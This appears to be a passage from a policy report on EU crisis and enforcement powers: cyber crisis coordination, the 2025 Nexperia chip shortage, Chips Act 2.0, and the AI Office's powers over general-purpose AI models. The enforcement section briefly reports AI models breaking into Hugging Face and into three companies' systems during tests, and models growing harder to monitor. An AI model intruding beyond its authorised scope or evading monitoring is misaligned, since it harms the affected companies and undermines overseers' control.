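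Much of the coordination takes place in EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises. It links the technical teams that analyse an attack with the ministers who make political decisions. If criminals encrypted hospital records in Spain, Portugal and France over one weekend, technical teams in the three countries would exchange details of the malicious software. The crisis managers would use EU-CyCLONe to compare how many hospitals had stopped operating, agree on what to tell the public and advise their governments. If the attack became a major political matter, the Council presidency could also activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response.

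The network cannot give orders to hospitals or software companies. National authorities do have binding powers under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, but mostly to make companies in important sectors protect their own systems.

### The Cyber Solidarity Act

The Cyber Solidarity Act, Regulation (EU) 2025/38, has been in force since February 2025. It supports shared systems for detecting attacks and pays for security tests in sectors such as health and energy. After a major incident, the Commission or EU-CyCLONe can ask ENISA to review what went wrong.

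The Act created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security companies that the EU has vetted and contracted in advance to help after serious attacks. In the hospital example, the Spanish authorities could request a team if their own experts were overwhelmed, and would have to receive an answer within 48 hours. The team could find out how the attackers got in, remove the malicious software and help restore the records. If nobody needs the contracted hours for an emergency, governments can use them for security tests.

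The reserve helps the victims of an attack and has no authority over anyone else. Neither the Act nor the blueprint lets the EU order a company to take an AI model or an online service offline. If investigators traced the hospital attack to a particular model, the team could close the gaps the model had exploited, but officials would need another law, such as the AI Act, to stop the model.

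## The Nexperia chip shortage of 2025 and the proposed second Chips Act

The Chips Act's crisis rules had their first real test in October 2025, when China restricted exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a chip maker headquartered in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. Nexperia is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes tens of billions of simple chips a year, and supplies nearly every major European carmaker. The Council did not activate the crisis stage, and the shortage eased after about a month, mainly through diplomacy. The Commission has since proposed replacing the Act with a new law.

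### From the Dutch order to the return of exports

On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies in which blacklisted firms hold at least half the shares. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on the blacklist, so the new rule covered Nexperia after a 60-day grace period, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025).

The next day, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. This national law lets the government intervene in a company to keep important goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it since 1952. *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (Mishra, 2025) reports that, for one year, Nexperia needed the government's consent to move parts of the business, dismiss executives or make other major strategic decisions.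 The state could block or reverse such decisions while daily production continued. Officials called the step "highly exceptional" (Euronews, 2025).

According to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government invoked the act because it believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. It feared that Europe would lose access to Nexperia's products in an emergency. American pressure may also have contributed. Bermingham's *EU says 'worst-case scenario avoided'* reports that Dutch court documents showed the US government had threatened to blacklist Nexperia's Dutch subsidiary unless the company removed its Chinese management.

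A separate court case began almost at the same time. Members of Nexperia's board had asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to intervene. On 1 October, the court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares with a trustee as interim measures. The Dutch government insists it had no part in the case.

China's commerce ministry restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites on 4 October. Nexperia makes wafers in Europe but ships many of them to China, where workers assemble and package them into finished chips. About 70% of its chips went through China, and the restrictions stopped those chips from returning to Europe.

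The Dutch ministry announced its order only on 12 October. Karremans later said that he had deliberately not told European allies, the United States or China in advance, according to Telecomlive's *Dutch minister defends Nexperia takeover amid chip supply strains* (2025). He could argue that this did not breach the Chips Act's duty to alert the Commission, because the danger on 30 September was of a future emergency and the actual shortage began only with China's response.

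DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an association of digital companies, warned on 27 October that production might stop. Two days later the carmakers' association, ACEA, reported that some of its members expected assembly lines to halt imminently (Agence Europe's *ACEA warns of disruption in automotive sector following Dutch takeover of Nexperia* (2025)). Nexperia suspended wafer deliveries to its Chinese assembly plant, so supplies would not have returned to normal immediately even if the export restrictions had ended.

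Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen held video meetings on 30 October with ACEA and the heads of the chip makers Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP, as Foo reported for Reuters. On 31 October she spoke to Nexperia and promised to work towards "a diplomatic breakthrough". By then the Commission had set up a task force to collect information on the shortage and had invited Nexperia to take part, according to *EU seeks diplomatic solution with Nexperia, EU tech chief says* (Foo and Landauro, 2025).

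China eased the restrictions in early November, after committing in a trade deal with the United States to let exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume. On 19 November, after talks with Chinese officials, Karremans suspended the Dutch order as "a constructive step". Deliveries continued in December, but the Commission still considered the situation uncertain.

The dispute over the company has outlasted the shortage. The Amsterdam court upheld its measures after a hearing in January 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. By August, Nexperia's Chinese business was separating further from the European factories (Li, *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, 2026). The Chinese business had begun looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025 and has since resumed work at its main assembly plant in Dongguan (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite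 Control Dispute*, 2026).

In November 2026, Nexperia was seeking US$2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants over this rival supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). That month, the court ordered Wingtech not to interfere in Nexperia, and the court-appointed officials overseeing the company planned to ask investors whether they wanted a stake in it (*Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, Evertiq, 2026).

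### Why the crisis stage stayed unused

The European Commission's June 2026 evaluation, part of its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), treats Nexperia as a "pre-crisis" problem. It mentions neither a proposal to the Council to activate the crisis stage nor a formal decision against one. The Netherlands briefed the other governments on Nexperia in December 2025 in a short note, *Nexperia update and next steps* (Council of the EU, 2025), which called for stronger supply chains and did not mention the crisis stage either. The Commission probably never proposed activation, though officials may have discussed it.

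The legal test was one obstacle, since car manufacturing is not one of the Act's critical sectors. The Commission does not say whether it ruled out the Nexperia shortage for this reason. The company's chips also have many uses outside cars, so the shortage might have met the test if it had prevented hospitals or power companies from repairing essential equipment.

Nobody could quickly establish whether that was happening. The task force, a subgroup of the European Semiconductor Board, had experts from only a handful of member states (the evaluation gives both six and eight), because the Commission thought that coordinating all 27 would take too long. But companies were still free to withhold the information it asked for. The task force also had to work out who was using the chips. A medical equipment manufacturer that buys from a distributor may not know which parts depend on a packaging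 plant in China, and the EU's monitoring largely leaves out distributors.

A third explanation is that activation would have achieved little. Priority-rated orders and common purchasing were not ready, and the Commission granted the first four plants their special status only that October. In any case, Europe mainly lacked packaging capacity. Compulsory information requests would have shown who was running out of chips, but would not have increased the supply.

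Diplomacy, by contrast, could address the cause, because a Chinese government decision had stopped the exports and only that government could reverse it. Declaring a crisis might also have encouraged companies to hoard chips. For a similar reason, the Commission does not share most of its monitoring results with industry. It says alarming news can cause a rush of orders that worsens a shortage.

The emergency measures probably weren't activated mainly because they offered little help and a diplomatic solution was possible. Even if the shortage had clearly met the legal test in mid-October, activation by the Council would mostly have let the Commission request information, at the risk of unsettling the market and the talks with China. The missing data matters more for the future, because it could also delay activation in a crisis where the measures would work.

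### How the Dutch law compares with the EU procedure

Karremans acted one day after it became clear that the American restrictions would apply to Nexperia, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*. He needed neither a vote nor another government's consent. However, the preparation had started earlier. The ministry already knew the company well and had made agreements with it, which Nexperia apparently stopped honouring.

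Twenty-seven days passed between China's restrictions and Virkkunen's meeting with Nexperia. By then the Commission had a task force and had spoken to the main companies, but it had no more legal power over them than at the start. The activation procedure, which runs from consulting the Board to a vote in the Council, had not begun.

The Dutch minister's order froze decisions inside one company to stop the manufacturer from leaving. The Chips Act is meant to direct scarce chips to critical users, and it does not allow the Commission to freeze a company's decisions at any stage.

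The Netherlands acted quickly, but other member states had no say in its decision. *When the chips are down*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned that the intervention risked causing the result it was meant to prevent. Karremans maintained that it had worked. The order may well have protected Nexperia's European operations, but China responded with restrictions that threatened car production across Europe. The Commission found effects on the car industry in several member states. A vote in the Council would have taken longer, but it would have given their governments a chance to ask how China might react.

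### The simulation of November 2025

On 24 November 2025, five days after the Netherlands suspended its order, the Commission held its simulation of a chip shortage in Brussels. National officials from the European Semiconductor Board and the Council working group on industry took part. A consortium of research institutes had prepared the exercise over several months, according to *Rehearsing the EU’s Response to Semiconductor Supply Disruptions* (2025) by Institut Montaigne, the French think tank that led the work.

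In the invented scenario, a disruption hit the world's major chip manufacturing centres. The participants worked out what this would mean for critical sectors such as energy, transport and health, and discussed how to respond, including with the Chips Act's emergency measures. The Commission's research service wrote a briefing for each country on its own situation.

The Commission was pleased with how actively the Board's members cooperated, but saw the need for a mandate to collect data before a crisis. The exercise tested the steps that lead to activation, but it could not show whether companies would supply accurate figures in time or whether officials could place and enforce an order. The briefings also gave participants a head start, but they came from the EU's existing supply chain maps, which cannot show how many chips a particular factory has left in a given week.

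### What the Commission learned about its own preparations

In its evaluation covering September 2023 to November 2025, the Commission credits the Board with improving coordination between governments but considers the EU's view of chip supply chains only partial. The main monitoring system relies on customs data, which record what crosses a border but not who depends on it. Information on materials, equipment and the companies that use chips remains scattered.

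The Commission and governments had run into the same problem earlier, when they asked companies about their stocks, suppliers and customers to assess the risks to supplies of advanced chips. Because the companies did not have to answer, the results were not detailed enough to identify the most important bottlenecks, according to the main part of the Commission's impact assessment. The Commission contrasts this with the United States, where the government can require companies to disclose data for national security purposes.

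The companies do not seem to have much better systems of their own. In the public consultation, only 32 of the 93 that answered the question (34%) had a system for monitoring their chip supply chain. Companies mostly rely on business contacts for early warnings. Some also complained that Commission departments and national governments sent them overlapping data requests.

The Commission has only around 20 staff for the whole Chips Act, while the office for the equivalent American law started with about 120. The Commission estimates that the monitoring costs companies, national authorities and the EU a total of about €3.6 million a year, which is very little compared with the damage a shortage could cause.

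These weaknesses were known before China restricted Nexperia's exports. According to *The European Chips Act*, a briefing for Parliament's research service (Lotito, 2026), the EU's Court of Auditors had concluded that the crisis mechanisms were "not yet ready for deployment", and the Council called for their completion in June 2025.

Lotito also questions how much the evaluation can prove. The Commission calls the limits of its evidence "rather marginal", but Lotito considers two years too short to judge whether the Act reduces dependence on foreign suppliers or softens a crisis. The evaluation also partly mixes evidence about the old law with people's expectations of the new one. Only seven industrial users of chips answered the survey meant for them, even though such companies suffer most directly from a shortage. The evidence that officials lacked data is still fairly convincing, because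 it comes from several separate exercises and it was not in the Commission's interest to exaggerate its own failures. But the Commission was about to ask for more powers, so it had some reason to stress how little data it had.

### The shortage of memory chips

Another shortage began in 2025 and is expected to last until at least 2027. AI data centres need huge numbers of memory chips, especially high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. Manufacturers have shifted production towards these more profitable chips, so ordinary memory has also become scarce and expensive. The Commission cites estimates from the market research firm IBS that, at their lowest point, put supply at 56% of demand for high-bandwidth memory and 58% for the standard working memory in computers.

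SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate both markets. Europe has no factories for these chips or for the flash memory used in data storage. New capacity takes years to build, and high-bandwidth memory needs special packaging that is also scarce.

The memory chip shortage might fit the Chips Act's legal test better than the Nexperia shortage did, since digital infrastructure is one of the critical sectors. But the Commission would have to show that it seriously harmed existing services, and a delay to a new AI data centre would probably not be enough. It is also debatable whether a boom in demand counts as a "serious disruption" of supply.

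If the Council activated the crisis stage, the Commission could not order European plants to make memory chips that none of them produces. It could try to buy some for governments, but it would be competing with the world's richest technology companies. A government that needed memory for hospital computers might do better to keep its existing machines for another year.

### What the second Chips Act would keep

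On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0, which would repeal the 2023 Act. Virkkunen had already named better information sharing as a lesson of the Nexperia shortage, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen in search of structural solutions for European semiconductor industry*. Much of the proposal's crisis chapter follows from that lesson.

The proposal would keep the definition of a crisis almost word for word, as Freshfields points out, along with the list of critical sectors, which would still leave out car manufacturing. It would not change the Council's role in activation, the three emergency measures or the maximum fines.

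If the Nexperia shortage happened again under the new law, ministers would therefore face the same legal question as in 2025, but they would probably have better evidence to help them answer it.

### Earlier questions and a shared data platform

The most important change would apply after an alert but before the crisis stage is activated. Companies can now ignore the Commission's questions during this period. The proposal would require them to answer, and a company that gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information would risk the same fines as during an active crisis stage. The requests would have to be proportionate and limited to what is strictly necessary.

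If this had been law in October 2025, the Commission could have demanded figures on stocks and capacity soon after an alert about China's restrictions. It might have known by mid-month which suppliers would run out first, and it would not have had to rely on voluntary answers to make its case for activation.

The proposal would also create a platform for companies to share data about the chip supply chain. Freshfields describes it as an industry-led "digital twin", a computer model of the supply chain. The platform would look for weak points, send early warnings and run stress tests. Production facilities with one of two special EU statuses would have to take part, while other companies could choose whether to join.

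Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), companies that join the platform would not have to answer the Commission's individual requests after an alert. This gives them a good reason to join, but it could also weaken the new power, because the platform would hold aggregated data without commercial secrets. Such data might show that Europe has six weeks' supply of a certain chip, but not that one manufacturer of dialysis machines has only three days' supply. The Commission could still request data from the platform, so the effect on its power will depend largely on how detailed that data is.

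### More companies open to priority orders

The proposal would replace the two existing statuses for chip plants with a broader one, the "European semiconductor technology initiative". It would also be open to companies that make materials or manufacturing equipment, package chips or do certain design work. A separate category, "strategic projects", would cover major cross-border ventures. In a crisis, the Commission could send priority-rated orders to companies in either category, and to those that had agreed to accept such orders in return for public support.

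Including packaging directly addresses what went wrong with Nexperia. If a suitable European packaging plant had been subject to these orders, the Commission could have asked it to process wafers for critical users during an active crisis stage. But Europe has little packaging capacity, and a plant would first have to adapt its equipment to another company's chips. Companies also get the new status only if they apply. An existing packaging firm that neither applied nor took public money could normally still refuse the orders.

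The Commission also wants a European factory that can make the most advanced chips, including those for AI, and combine them in advanced packages. Pilot production might begin between 2030 and 2033, so Europe would continue to lack such chips for years.

Alongside the law, the Commission plans to publish a blueprint for managing chip crises by the second quarter of 2027. It is meant to set out who does what before and during a crisis, building on the simulation of November 2025. Companies and officials complained that the practical steps for using the emergency measures were unclear, and the blueprint could help with this. The Commission says the steps depend heavily on the crisis, which is true, but a written procedure could at least settle who contacts whom and who prepares the proposal to the Council.

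### Industry reactions and the negotiations

Many industry groups stated their positions before the Commission published its proposal. In its paper *Chips Act 2*, Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, asked lawmakers not to make supply chain reporting mandatory. Other companies worried about revealing trade secrets or breaking competition law by sharing data with rivals. Industry representatives also feared that the crisis measures would create a lot of paperwork.

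Airbus and the gas producer Air Liquide wanted the EU to have a fuller map of the chip supply chain that included bottlenecks in other goods and materials. The engineering company Siemens wanted the Board to talk regularly with industry and with companies that use chips. A company can want a better overview of the market and still prefer that others supply the data. This is the platform's main difficulty, because a voluntary system works only if enough companies contribute.

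DIGITALEUROPE's *Chips Act 2.0* (2025), published during the Nexperia dispute, argued that the new law should focus less on emergencies and called for a long-term industrial policy to make Europe more competitive in chips. More European production would help in some shortages, but new factories take years to build, and information requests can begin much sooner.

Freshfields expects the wider range of companies subject to the crisis rules to be among the most disputed points. Parliament and the Council must both approve the law and may still change it. It was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, and by early December there were no reports that the two had agreed on a text. The 2023 Act therefore still applies, and the Commission's blueprint may be ready before the law it is meant to accompany.

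## The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026

Under the AI Act, the Commission can act against a general-purpose AI model without the Council vote it needs to use its emergency powers under the Chips Act and IMERA. It can question the model's provider, test the model, request its withdrawal and fine a provider that refuses. Providers have had obligations under these rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

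### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. This definition clearly covers the models behind the major chatbots, but not models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

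Specialised models are harder to classify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses ESM3, a protein biology model whose status is unclear, partly because the Commission's guidelines contain a language requirement. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could revise them on its own or interpret "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3. Until then, the provider of such a model could argue that none of the Commission's powers apply, even if the model helped somebody design a toxin.

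Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. Developers replace their leading models often, so the later deadline mostly benefits older models.

### When a model poses systemic risk

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the most capable models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. The harm may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the Commission does not have to wait for it to happen. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)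 gives examples including biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can qualify as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The second is for the Commission to designate the model, using criteria in an annex.

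According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that this can happen while the model is still in training. The Commission can designate the model even if the provider does not notify it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons.

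Lawyers disagree about whether capability alone is enough to trigger the stricter duties. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Article 52 partly supports this, because it allows a provider to show that, exceptionally, its very capable model poses no such risk. But the burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them and the stricter duties apply.

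### Duties and incident reports

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
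- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay"

The Act sets no number of days for these reports. The deadlines come from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drew up and companies may choose to sign. Signatories must send a first report within:

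- two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days of a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days of a death
- 15 days of other serious harm, for example to people's health or to property

The law firm BCLP describes the first two limits. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Signatories must also look for incidents, for example in media reports and research papers, and give users a way to report them. The Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one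 reason for a company to delay.

Providers that have not signed the Code must show that they comply in some other adequate way. They could argue that a report made after a week was still "without undue delay". This matters for Meta, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as the most prominent large provider outside the Code in May 2026.

### Alerts, questions and evaluations

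The Commission can begin a case by itself, but the Act also lets a scientific panel of 60 independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, according to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). It must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to, and must first inform the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states.

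The Commission usually starts by requesting information. It can ask for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines, and the provider "shall supply" the information. These requests can cover how a product works and whether it is safe, unlike the questions the Commission can ask under IMERA.

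If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself to check compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, with or without an alert from the panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board first. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March. In an emergency, the Office would therefore presumably consult the Board's members in writing.

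*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for these cases, lets the Commission demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the company can't follow the tests and prepare for them. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including panel members, after checking for conflicts of interest such as contracts with the provider in the previous 12 months.

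### Measures and fines

Article 93 lists what the Commission may ask of a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to providers of general-purpose models in general
- to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
- to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

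The first point does not cover Article 55, which sets the duties for the riskiest models. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but if it wants better safeguards, it probably has to evaluate the model and use the second point.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information, access or measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. A promise can be quicker than a contested decision, and the provider's engineers know what is technically possible. But a provider could also use the talks to stall, because the Act sets no time limit on them.

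The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer questions properly, denies access to a model or ignores a request under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the Act sets the same maximum for all four violations.

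Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Whether a company has to obey a request

Under the Act, national authorities "require" a company to correct an AI system, while Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures concerning a model. Article 93 also lacks the words "shall supply", which Article 91 uses for information requests. A provider could therefore argue that it is free to decline a request for measures.

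Article 101 makes the argument that these requests are voluntary a weak one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the Commission may fine a provider that does not comply with a measure requested under Article 93. Lawmakers wrote a truly voluntary request into IMERA, under which the Commission must tell the company that it may refuse, and refusal carries no penalty. A request under Article 93 is therefore best understood as an obligation, despite its name. A provider that disagreed with one could probably challenge it in court.

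The same question arose over the AI Office's first letters, titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, and only a formal decision obliges it to reply. The AI Act makes no such distinction, and a company that ignored one of the letters would risk a fine.

But a fine does not remove a model from the market. If a company ignores a national authority's order to correct an AI system, the authority must ban or restrict the system. The articles on models contain no equivalent step. The Commission would also need national authorities' help to take coercive measures on their territory, as *Regulating AI Agents* explains.

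A rich company might therefore decide to pay the fine rather than comply. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue, or about €66 million for the company in the earlier examples with a turnover of €6 million a day. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, it would earn that much there in 55 days. The Commission could probably fine the company again if it continued to refuse, but would have to hear it each time. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties, which grow with each day of delay, but sets no rate for them. The AI Office can impose daily penalties over AI systems, so if the same company also made the chatbot, the Office might do better to act against the chatbot.

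### Whether an evaluation must come first

Christoph describes the powers as steps that escalate from questions to evaluations to measures. This is a sensible way to run an investigation, but the Act does not make every step compulsory. In the European Commission's text of Article 93, only the power to request risk reduction depends on an evaluation. Compliance measures, restriction, withdrawal and recall do not require one.

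Suppose a newly released model helps criminals break into hospital networks. The Commission would have to consult the AI Board and evaluate the model before requesting that the provider add a filter against such requests. Somewhat oddly, it could request that the provider take the whole model off the market without doing either.

The Commission would need good evidence to justify the strictest measure, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate and Article 93 allows only those that are necessary and appropriate. A provider would object that the strictest measure cannot need the least evidence, and judges might well sympathise. The Commission would have to explain why a filter was not enough. An evaluation would be the most obvious way to show this, but the evidence could also come from an incident report, a national cybersecurity agency or the company's own account of what happened.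 The procedural rules also let the Commission request measures before it opens proceedings for a fine.

The Commission can probably request a withdrawal without an evaluation if it has other solid evidence and milder measures would fail or come too late, though no court has ruled on this. A careful Commission might start an evaluation anyway and request a temporary restriction in the meantime.

### Acting before the provider has been heard

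Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the general market surveillance law, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows. Those rights are in Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). As with AI systems, the Commission must normally hear the provider before taking a measure, but it can hold the hearing afterwards if the measure is urgent for health, safety or another public interest that the law protects.

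The Commission can therefore request a withdrawal first and hear the provider later. A provider could not easily dispute this while also claiming that requests are not binding, because it would be demanding a hearing about something it was free to ignore. The exception does not cover fines, because Article 101 requires a hearing before every fine, with no exception for urgency. In the first weeks, the Commission could therefore threaten a fine but not impose one.

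The procedural rules of July 2026 give the Commission a second way to act urgently. Before opening proceedings, it may order interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected interest. These can include preventing a model from being made available on the market. Unlike a request under Article 93, an interim measure is clearly an order. But the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the provider broke the Act, which it may not have if a model turns out to be dangerous even though the provider took every precaution.

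The legal basis of the Commission's power to order interim measures is uncertain. The Commission's rules are an implementing act, which must stay within the law it applies. They are based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which allow the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither provision mentions interim measures, and Article 101 does not list disobeying one as a ground for a fine. The Commission could cite the *Camera Care* case of 1980, in which the Court of Justice accepted that it had an unwritten power to order interim measures in competition cases, and the approval of the rules by the committee of member states. A provider would still have a serious argument that the power is unlawful, so the Commission would be safer using Article 93, either alone or together with the power in its rules.

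### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says that the Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. The Office has held such dialogues since 2025. On 3 August 2026, the Commission announced three new channels, one each for complaints about AI systems, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other companies' models. The procedural rules entered into force a week later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

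The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), but did not confirm them publicly until 1 September. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Virkkunen said that some developers did not receive a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026).

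Two incidents soon gave the AI Office something more specific to ask about. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to an article on Euronext, Commission officials told reporters that both providers had informed them before going public. This seems to contradict Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a blog post, unless the complaint was about Parliament.

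On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models. According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

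In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these were new formal requests.

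By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently done no more than ask questions. There were no reports that it had evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered interim measures, requested a measure under Article 93 or fined a provider.

### Strong powers in a small office

Christoph counts the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. A single authority can demand a model's source code and fine its provider, so cases should not get stuck between 27 national regulators, as some privacy cases have. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act is fairly encouraging. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, and Christoph thinks this persuaded other platforms to take the rules seriously. But none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

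The main doubt is whether the AI Office has enough qualified people. Virkkunen told Parliament in a reply before August that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds. Stan gives a similar figure of 36 for the evaluation unit. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has now. The scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, can help, but Christoph warns that few independent experts are qualified to test the most advanced models.

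Until August, the Office also depended on companies to give it voluntary access to their models. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, which The Decoder took as a sign of the regulators' weakness. Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. It declined to meet members of Parliament about the model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, and Regnier said that the Commission would get access from August "if needed", according to IAPP. The Commission can now demand such access, but it still needs people who know what to test.

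A small staff matters much more if a company denies that its model is dangerous than if it reports an incident honestly, because the AI Office can rely on an honest company's own evidence. Uuk describes an open letter from Pour Demain and other civil society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

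The Commission faces a political problem that more staff would not solve. It runs the AI Office but also handles trade relations with the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Euronews reported in January 2026 that Washington was pressing the EU to roll back its digital rules. The Commission still opened its Grok investigation that month, a few weeks after fining X, so American pressure does not always stop it. But ordering changes to a social network is a smaller step than asking an American company to withdraw its best model, which European businesses and public services may rely on. The Commission would have to expect protests from member states as well as Washington.

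## How many days each power would take to use

EU law sets few deadlines for officials in a crisis. IMERA and the Chips Act don't limit how long the Commission may take to propose activation or how long the Council may take to vote. The AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to request that a company withdraw a model. Most of the fixed periods give companies time to answer questions or defend themselves. Any estimate of how fast a power would work therefore depends on assumptions beyond what the laws specify.

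Each estimate runs from day 0, when an authority first receives a warning, to the first day a company has a legal duty to act. Weekends count, so 20 working days become 28 days.

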